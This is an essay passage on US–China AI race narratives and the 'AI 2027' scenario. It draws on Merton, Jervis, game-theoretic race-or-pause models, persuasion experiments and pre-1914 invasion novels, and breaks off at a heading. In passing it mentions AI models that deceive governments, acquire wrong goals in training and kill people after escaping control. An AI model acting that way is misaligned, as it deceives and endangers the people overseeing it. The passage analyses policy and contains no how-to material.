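Kahl counts five AI races between the United States and China, including one to the frontier and one to adopt AI across the economy. To judge the scenarios, it is enough to distinguish three contests that people often confuse. American companies are racing one another. The two governments are competing to use AI for economic growth and military strength. According to the scenarios, they are also racing, or soon will be, to build superintelligence first.

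American companies are racing each other. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars and say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Kahl observes that when people in Silicon Valley talk about winning, they usually mean a company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, while people in Washington mean the United States. A few Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI, on much smaller budgets. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

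AI companies have an interest in persuading Washington that the race is between countries. A rule that slows every American company equally needn't hurt any of them much against its American rivals, but it looks dangerous if the real rival is China. OpenAI's comments on the government's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal, from faster datacentre construction to looser copyright rules. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, also wants America to stay ahead. Its *2028* (2026) warns that there is only "a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition with China, because AI could soon alter the balance of power.

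The US and China are also competing over using AI, and both governments admit it. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the official message at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 was to keep an "application-oriented approach". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan seeks "global dominance" largely by getting other countries to use American technology. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. Kahl thinks America is ahead at the frontier, but that China is much closer or winning in almost every other AI race. He expects China to do best at building AI into physical products.

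Neither country can permanently win this second race, to adopt AI. A country that adopts AI slowly in one decade loses money and perhaps some military strength, but it can catch up in the next. Neither government would have to keep using a model it suspected of deceiving it just to protect a two-month lead. That pressure exists only if the first country to reach superintelligence wins for good.

Public evidence for a race of that kind between the two governments is weak. The American side comes closer to one. Under Biden, several senior officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, and they designed chip controls partly to keep China from getting there. Under Trump, officials talk more about racing but believe less in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and selling H200 chips to China makes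 little sense if the goal is to win a race that depends on chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the American government hasn't raced consistently either. On the Chinese side, the companies' ambitions and the local programmes suggest that Beijing could join such a race fairly quickly, but they don't show that it has.

American politicians rarely say which race they mean. The Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". He then listed the economy, the military, science and education, which all belong to the second race. The U.S.-China Commission used the same rivalry to justify a programme for the third race.

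*AI 2027* also moves from one race to another when China steals Agent-2. Readers who see the first two races in the news may not notice that the third is still a forecast. People in China notice when Americans present the third race as fact. The Action Plan, released in July 2025 just before a large AI conference in Shanghai, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at the conference said this wording made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

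## How can a forecast of a race make the race more or less likely?

A prediction about people can become true or false because they hear it and act on it, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and critics of race scenarios still rely on it. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, says in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* that talk of a US–China AI arms race is "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism". That could be true of *AI 2027*, but a forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts.

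### Beliefs that make themselves true

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His main example is a healthy bank in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. No bank can repay everyone at once, so the bank fails, and the people who spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

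Another of his examples is closer to the AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

Merton mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy in a footnote. A "suicidal prophecy" changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true, and *AI 2027* expresses the hope that its scenario will have this effect. The scenario would look like a bad forecast if it helped to prevent a race and a very good one if it helped to start one, so we can't tell from its accuracy which effect it had.

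In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Michael Biggs (2011) proposes the stricter test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If everyone in Washington became convinced that Beijing had no interest in superintelligence, and American companies still raced one another just as fast, then the earlier belief about China would be an excuse for the race and not its cause.

Biggs also describes "reactive conflict", in which one side attacks because it thinks the other is aggressive, and the other fights back. The side under attack doesn't have to share the belief or even know about it. *AI 2027* could therefore help draw China into a race even if no one in China read it, as long as American officials acted on it in ways Beijing could see.

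People act on doubtful beliefs like these when one mistake is much worse than the other. Depositors who only suspect that their bank is failing may still empty their accounts, because they lose very little if they are wrong and would lose everything by waiting if they are right. An official who thinks that the first superintelligence will settle who rules the world is in a similar position. Biggs adds that a theory motivates people especially well when it mixes prediction with recommendation, and he sums up one such theory, Marxism, as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" Aschenbrenner makes the same kind of argument when he says that if a government project is inevitable, "earlier seems better."

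But false alarms don't always come true. Biggs found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent American banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story. Solvent banks survived because their large depositors knew more about their finances and stayed calm. Good intelligence or inspections could similarly reassure two countries that suspect each other of racing.

### The security dilemma

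In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) describes a problem he calls the security dilemma: many of the things a country does to protect itself make other countries less secure. As a result, countries that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off any other country's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British thought it could only be meant for attack, while the Germans saw their own ships and colonies at Britain's mercy.

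Jervis compares the problem to a stag hunt. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone would rather have the stag, but each will stay only if he trusts the rest. Jervis points out that a hunter who voices his doubts makes things worse, because the others begin to fear that he will leave. They then become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go. An American who publishes a forecast that China will race is voicing the same kind of doubt.

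Jervis found an early example in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It omitted the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. By contrast, the characters in *AI 2027* discuss mutual restraint several times, but they never manage it without their AIs.

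Jervis thought the strongest cause of the dilemma was the fear of being the only one to hold back. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. In both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, a few months can decide the outcome, so both favour the supporters' view.

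### The 2018 warning

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), applied this reasoning to AI seven years before *AI 2027* came out. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. For example, it could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. They wanted AI researchers to find other ways of describing the competition that would encourage people to work together.

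According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely. Chatham House (2023) added that once people assume AI development is a race, they have little room to ask whether anyone should be racing.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics, but its warning had little visible effect. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a later study of anti-Chinese rhetoric, reports that talk of an arms race grew more prominent over five years despite such warnings. This is consistent with Merton's view that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the belief that started it, and that telling them the truth probably isn't enough.

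The warning also has a limit, because if China really is racing, a forecast of a race is accurate and keeping quiet won't make anyone safer.

### A worked example

A game shows how the same story can push readers toward racing or toward restraint. Two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. A country gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This is an assurance game, like the stag hunt and the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*.

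Let *p* be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3. An official who puts *p* at 0.5 expects 2 points from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so prefers to race.

The official then reads a race scenario and becomes convinced that a racing country may lose control of its AI. Racing alone now looks worth only 2 points, and racing together only 1. The average value of racing falls to 1 + *p*, and restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. If the official still put *p* at 0.5, the story would have worked as a warning.

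But the story also shows a rival racing, so *p* probably falls too. If it falls to 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.4, so the official now favours restraint. At 0.25, restraint is worth 1 and racing 1.25, so the official still wants to race. Two readers who start with the same opinions and find the ending equally frightening can therefore favour opposite policies if the story lowers their trust in the other country by different amounts. Only studies of real readers can show how far that trust falls.

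These numbers overstate how much the story encourages restraint, because they leave the score for restraining alone at 0. In *AI 2027* a misaligned AI kills people in every country, including any that held back. If that danger lowers the score for racing alone by a point, it should also lower the score for restraining alone by a point, to −1. Restraint is then the better choice only if *p* is above 1/2, so the official who ended up at 0.4 goes back to racing.

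A story in which the winner rules the world permanently makes restraining alone look even worse. If the official values that outcome at −3, they need the same level of confidence as before reading anything.

| What the official believes | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
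| Racing may mean losing control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The rival's AI could kill us too | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| The winner also rules for good | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |

A race scenario could in principle raise *p*. If American and Chinese leaders both believed the race ending of *AI 2027*, and each knew that the other did, each would have good reason to expect restraint. The scenario offers some encouragement, because China keeps asking for a pause in it. But it also shows people on both sides learning about the danger and carrying on, so a reader could easily conclude that knowing about the danger isn't enough to stop anyone.

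Some people assume a low *p* before they read anything. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, supporters of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever America did. If that is right, *p* is close to zero and America should race in every version of this game. The claim deserves far more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the whole decision depends on it and the public evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is weak.

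### When trust doesn't help

In the table's last row, racing alone is worth 5 points, more than mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraint is worth 4*p*, so racing is better for every *p*. Even an official who is certain that the other country will hold back expects 5 points from racing and 4 from restraint. Diplomats therefore can't prevent a race by building trust, because each country would still gain by exploiting the other's restraint.

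A story can help in this situation only by changing what people think the outcomes are worth, and a mildly frightening story isn't enough. If the official takes one point off each of the racing scores, racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better unless the rival is certain to hold back. If racing alone falls to 3 and racing together to 1, this becomes an assurance game, and restraint is better when *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, is above 1/2.

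Jervis notes that players who expect to meet repeatedly can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating now would lose them the other side's cooperation later. Someone who expects the race to superintelligence to happen only once will find little reassurance in this.

Nobody can tell what incentives two countries face just by watching them race. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when going fast isn't clearly good for them, selfishly or otherwise. If she is right, companies and governments that are plainly racing may be wrong about what they stand to gain or lose, and a forecast that corrects the mistake could change their minds.

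### A model of when countries would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues present a more detailed model. Most of them are philosophers, and two work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. They argue that even a purely self-interested country could be better off with a moratorium.

Their model has two countries that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hits both. Pausing removes the danger. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave outcomes this bad at least a 10 per cent chance.

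If the race ends without a catastrophe, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser scores 0. If there is a catastrophe, each country scores −*C*. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

The result depends mostly on *C*. For two equally capable countries, with *W* at 1 and only a little luck in who wins, their formulas give the following:

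- **If *C* is below about 1.6,** both countries race, even if they know that a pause would be safer.
- **If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9,** each country wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. Both pausing and both racing are stable.
- **If *C* is above about 8.9,** each country pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, whether a country pauses again depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Roussel and colleagues don't calculate how much trust is needed, but it can be worked out from their formulas. A country that puts *C* at 2 has to be 79 per cent confident that its rival will pause, compared with 48 per cent at a *C* of 3 and 20 per cent at 5. As in the worked example, the more a country fears a catastrophe, the less it needs to trust its rival.

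*C* stands for what governments think of the danger. Even 8.9 may seem low if you think superintelligence could kill everyone, because it's hard to imagine a victory so good that extinction is only nine times as bad. But a government that expects to lose control only for a while, or only of some systems, could put *C* much lower.

The model also applies when the countries aren't equal. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will then agree to a joint pause however small *C* is, because it would probably win without taking a risk. The country behind will agree only if *C* is above about 3.7, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. For some values of *C*, the leader pauses while the follower races. In *AI 2027* the roles are reversed, perhaps because OpenBrain has assured the American leaders that its AI is obedient.

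Race scenarios can change a reader's opinion of more than *C*. When *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, equal countries are willing to pause together at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. A story that makes victory look total therefore makes pausing less likely, the opposite of one that makes catastrophe look worse. Roussel and colleagues also found that countries are more willing to pause when they are less sure who would win. If luck plays twice as large a part, a country will pause by itself at a *C* of about 2.2, down from 8.9. They describe the part played by luck as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one country always wins in their formulas, so the number measures how much luck decides which one. A scenario that convinces readers that a two-month lead is decisive would therefore make pausing less attractive.

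The model has some serious weaknesses. One country still wins even when both pause, and if *W* is 1 the loser still gets nothing, so the "moratorium" is a slower race with no accidents, not a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence. The model also assumes that pausing always makes the winner's AI safe, which the researchers in *AI 2027* can't be sure of. And the danger from racing stays at 15 per cent whether the countries are nearly level or years apart, although the usual complaint about close races is that they leave no time for safety.

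Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, so *C* is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This is good evidence of public concern but weaker evidence of concern among the people now in charge. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and noted that its staff cuts in early 2025 included most of the federal employees working on AI.

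### Could the story draw China in?

The "triple risk" in that October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues think China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and they warn that China "may feel compelled" to join one if the American story gains acceptance.

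The worked example shows that a small loss of confidence might be enough to start a race. Suppose Chinese officials start with the scores in the first row of the table and think there is a 70 per cent chance that America will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 2.8 to them and racing 2.7, so they hold back. Then they hear American leaders declare that the race is on, and their confidence falls to 60 per cent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. American officials see this, lower their own *p*, and claim they were right all along, but their original belief about China was false until American leaders acted on it.

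Rendall and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show any Chinese leader reasoning this way. The Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference said that American race talk made it harder to argue for safety in China, which is some evidence for it. But Chinese officials can also judge America by its actions. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips. Officials who gave more weight to the chip sales than to the slogan might not lower their *p*.

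### What two-country games leave out

All of these games have two players, but AI has many developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports a set of simulation games in which races developed between companies alone, between government-backed companies, and directly between governments.

More players make restraint harder. In the stag hunt, if one hunter deserts, the others lose the stag. Suppose five companies play the game with the scores in the table's first row, and a single racer is enough to undo the benefit of the others' restraint. If one company thinks each of its four rivals is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent. That is just short of the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself, so it may race even though it trusts each rival.

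A game between countries also treats each country as having a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president thinks about the next election, and that what helps a party over four years may hurt the country over twenty. Some groups profit from the race whoever wins, including the technology companies that Transformer reports are promoting the story of a race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A politician who depends on such groups could vote to race even knowing that restraint would be better for the country.

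Finally, the games assume that leaders accept the danger once someone has explained it to them. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could make a war less likely, since few leaders would bomb a datacentre to stop something they don't believe in. A bigger problem is leaders who believe in superintelligence but don't believe anyone could lose control of it. When they read a race scenario, they may accept the spies, the two-month lead and the enormous prize, but dismiss the extinction as invented. For them the threshold stays at 2/3 while *p* falls, so the story can only make them keener to race.

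## What do experiments and earlier war forecasts show about vivid scenarios?

A race story makes its readers favour restraint only if the fear of racing it adds outweighs the trust in the other country it takes away. The threshold example shows how these two effects combine, but not how large they are in real readers. Psychologists have studied the effects of picturing a future event since the 1970s, and a few newer experiments use stories about AI, some of which involve China. Historians have also had decades to work out what changed because of three older sets of stories and forecasts about a coming war, all of which reached huge audiences.

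### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) had 97 students imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter win rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for the college football team that had won the previous year's championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Some students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, which made no further difference.

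The students knew they were only imagining, so telling readers that a scenario is plausible but not certain may protect them less than its writers hope. It also matters which future people picture. Readers of *AI 2027* imagine a US–China race in both endings, the one where humanity dies and the one where it survives.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects on people's beliefs about themselves. As Reynolds and co-authors recount in a later chapter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The 1982 team also tested behaviour by telling some householders in Arizona about the advantages of cable television and asking others to imagine themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20 per cent of the first group signed up and about 47 per cent of the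 second. That is a large difference for a few minutes of imagining, though buying cable television is very different from deciding on arms control.

The later chapter also reports that imagining a disease made students think they were more likely to catch it only if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as aches and tiredness. If the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining them made the disease seem less likely. Most readers can easily picture spies, stolen files and warships around Taiwan, but they will find it much harder to picture an AI acquiring the wrong goals during training. If the result carries over, *AI 2027* could make the race seem more likely and misalignment less likely, which would weaken the story as a warning.

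### Why extra detail persuades

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension as well as an invasion. But the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

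This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Readers of a published scenario also see only one version. Someone who gives little thought to the claim that America and China will race to superintelligence may find it convincing once it comes with details such as worried hawks in Beijing, chips at a nuclear power plant and a theft in February.

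Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A race follows from such a chain, but there are many ways it might not happen. Beijing may be content to copy the Americans cheaply, investors may lose patience, or an accident may frighten both governments. Each of these looks improbable and would make a weak story, so a reader who judges by the story will underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens.

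Changing how the question is asked can reduce this error. In another of their experiments, 65 per cent of 147 students gave a higher estimate for the men in a survey who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all the men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when a new group first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 11 per cent in a version that also asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. Printing odds beside each step of a scenario, like Lifland's rough odds on the AI's exact goals, might help in the same way.

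### Fear works better with a remedy

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in all and found that people who saw a more frightening message moved towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations compared with people who saw a milder one or none. This modest effect puts the typical person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Contrary to what many people believe, the study found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

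The effect was twice as large (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21) when the message also said that people could do what it recommended or that doing it would work. More fear didn't make up for leaving out such a statement. In the 21 samples that compared moderately frightening messages with highly frightening ones, the extra fear made no difference.

*Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, found less evidence that fear alone works. It included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and measured what people did, not what they said they would do. Only six studies qualified, and in those a threat changed behaviour only when people had a response they believed in. The two teams disagree about whether fear without a remedy has a small effect or none, but both found that a remedy helps.

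*AI 2027* is frightening but recommends no official remedy, so readers have to find their own, and most private citizens won't have one. An American official can ask for tighter chip controls, more datacentres and better security without China's permission, but a verified slowdown needs China to agree and then comply. If people act on fear when they are confident that they can carry out the response, policies that help America race have an advantage unrelated to their merits.

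Another of Tannenbaum and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. Fear moved people 0.43 standard deviations towards something they had to do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 towards something they had to keep doing. Approving a budget is the first kind of action, and inspecting another country's datacentres, which goes on for years, is the second.

Applying these findings to AI race scenarios is a long extrapolation, since about four-fifths of the samples concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed the audience's own risk changed all three. In one 1965 experiment in the collection, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive (effect size 0.84) and a threat to the nation wasn't (0.01),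 though each figure is based on fewer than 30 people.

### Experiments with stories about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that even headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. Across three experiments, a total of 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits of AI. A LessWrong post about the study is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A race scenario might likewise make readers more afraid of AI without making them any less afraid of China.

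In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in America, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics, and how vivid readers found the stories explained the difference. *AI 2027* has hardly any such victims. Its leaders have titles but no names, and it describes the deaths of billions of people in a few sentences. The closest it has to individual characters are companies, countries and AIs.

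The most informative experiment on remedies is in an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased people's estimates of the danger and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9 per cent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

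All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the articles weren't significant. Fear and the belief that regulation would work both increased support, and the belief seems to have mattered more. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, but the finding agrees with the research on health. It also suggests that fear by itself can build support for a pause when someone proposes a specific one.

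In other experiments, alarming forecasts have not always raised concern. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment by Anil Menon and a co-author named Zhang. People who read that AI breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more worried about their jobs than people who read that the breakthroughs were far off. The date in the title of *AI 2027* may therefore worry the general public less than its authors or critics think.

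Audiences who chose to hear about the subject change their views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent at a Harvard book talk. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least. The study had no control group, and people who go to such a talk are more open to persuasion than most, as are people who finish *AI 2027*.

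An experiment published in October 2026 shows most clearly that making a danger feel real doesn't determine what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with AI about their own lives in a future where a policy risk had come true. Compared with reading a standard vignette, this made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount on both topics studied (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but it shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 on satellite cybersecurity and only 0.16 on science funding.

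Some campaigners think stories like *AI 2027* are the wrong tool for persuading the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people shy away from reminders of death and can't intuitively grasp exponential growth, so the scenario in *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic.

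The ranking is useful to anyone running a petition, but the message ranked last can still persuade people, as the headlines did. The point about death is also weaker than it seems, because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the theory behind it and found support for none of them. And if ordinary voters dismiss the story, its effect will depend even more on the small number of officials, researchers and executives who take it seriously.

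### Experiments with China in the story

The experiment closest to this subject appeared in 2019, long before *AI 2027*, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter from the AI governance research group GovAI. Americans read one of three short articles or none. The first quoted a national security official saying that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an AI arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war. The third gave much the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

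Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China and Hawking's appeal changed little. Musk's and Hawking's warnings about war were very similar, so the difference in their effects may be due to the messenger or to chance.

The study is also flawed for the present purpose because everyone in it, including the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment can therefore compare messages about a race among people who already believe in one, but it can't show how that belief affects them. The researchers treated the race as background, which is what worries critics of race scenarios.

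Many people also saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. They weakly agreed that America should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and weakly agreed that it should work with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Politicians could also cite newer polls in support of either policy. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's picture of a race for dominance.

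One small experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did use a crisis story about the race. Its 42 participants came from a LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half first had to imagine being the American president at a time when China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, Beijing planned to hand it control of the military within days or weeks, and all the president's advisers recommended an immediate strike. Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation in the next hundred years.

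| Event in the next 100 years | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to make chemical or biological weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of labs and datacentres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The frightening story about China raised every estimate and seems to have made a deal look more likely, the opposite of what the normalization reading predicts. But 38 per cent of those who read it, which would be about eight people, authorized the strike. With so few participants, all from a community that already thinks a lot about AI, either result could easily disappear in a larger study. The story also describes a Chinese breakthrough and a decision about bombing, whereas *AI 2027* describes a race that both countries could lose.

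Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some people read a race scenario, others read the same story without China or with a deal at the end, and a control group reads nothing about a race. Researchers would have to ask separately about the danger from AI and trust in the other country, because a single question about "concern" would combine the two. They would also need Chinese participants. American readers don't start out neutral. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of transcripts from CNN and Fox News, found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020.

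### Three earlier warnings of war

Laboratory studies measure people's opinions a few minutes after they read something. To see what happens over years, we can look at earlier stories that forecast wars and what followed when newspapers, ministers and generals took them up, although we can't know what would have happened without those stories.

| Story or forecast | The enemy | Who suffers | The remedy on offer |
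|---|---|---|---|
| British invasion novels, 1871–1914 | Usually Germany | Britain | A bigger army and navy, and a hunt for spies |
| Missile-gap forecasts, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union | America and its allies | More American missiles |
| *The Day After*, 1983 | The Soviet Union, but the film doesn't settle who fired first | Both countries | None in particular |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | China, then both countries' AIs | Everyone | None that the authors endorse |
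| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China and its AI | Mainly China's government | A short pause, then victory |

### Invasion novels and the hunt for spies

The British invasion novel began with an insider, an army engineer named George Chesney who wanted military reform. In 1871, soon after Prussia had beaten France, he published *The Battle of Dorking*, in which an old man tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking army conquered an unprepared Britain. The Prime Minister, William Gladstone, complained in a speech that such alarmism made the country look ridiculous abroad and would cost taxpayers money.

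William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* serialized in 1906, looks even more like a modern scenario forecast. It gives dates, troop movements and the text of official proclamations. Lord Roberts, a former head of the army who was campaigning for compulsory military training, helped plan the fictional German campaign. The newspaper's owner then changed the invasion route to pass through towns where he could sell more papers.

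The novels had their clearest effect on British intelligence. Le Queux followed his invasion novel with *Spies of the Kaiser* in 1909, and readers wrote in to report suspicious foreigners. James Edmonds, an army officer who ran a tiny counter-espionage section and knew Le Queux, passed such reports to a government committee as evidence of a German spy network. That year the committee recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which later became MI5 and MI6. Germany did have some agents in Britain collecting naval information, but there was no large network of spies preparing for an invasion.

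It's much harder to show that the novels led to more weapons. In 1909, after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government agreed to build eight new battleships instead of the four it had planned. But the campaign grew out of Admiralty estimates of German shipbuilding, and Germany was building a powerful fleet. Roberts never got the compulsory military training that *The Invasion of 1910* was meant to promote. Parliament introduced conscription only in 1916, during the First World War.

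The British government chose Rosyth, on the North Sea, for a naval base before Erskine Childers published *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), a novel about two yachtsmen who discover a German invasion plan. Childers mentions the decision in a postscript, so another popular story, that the novel persuaded the Admiralty to build there, is wrong. The book did have some influence on naval officers, and it helped to send British spies to Germany. In 1910 Germany caught two British officers spying on the coast where the novel is set, and one of them told the court that he had read it three times.

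*AI 2027* also has a named enemy, foreign spies and authors with inside knowledge. Its moral is very different, because Britain loses in the novels for lack of weapons, while in the race ending everyone dies, including the people of the best-armed country. But Edmonds used the part of the fiction that supported what his office already wanted, and an official today could do the same by citing the theft of Agent-2 and leaving out the extinction.

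### The missile gap

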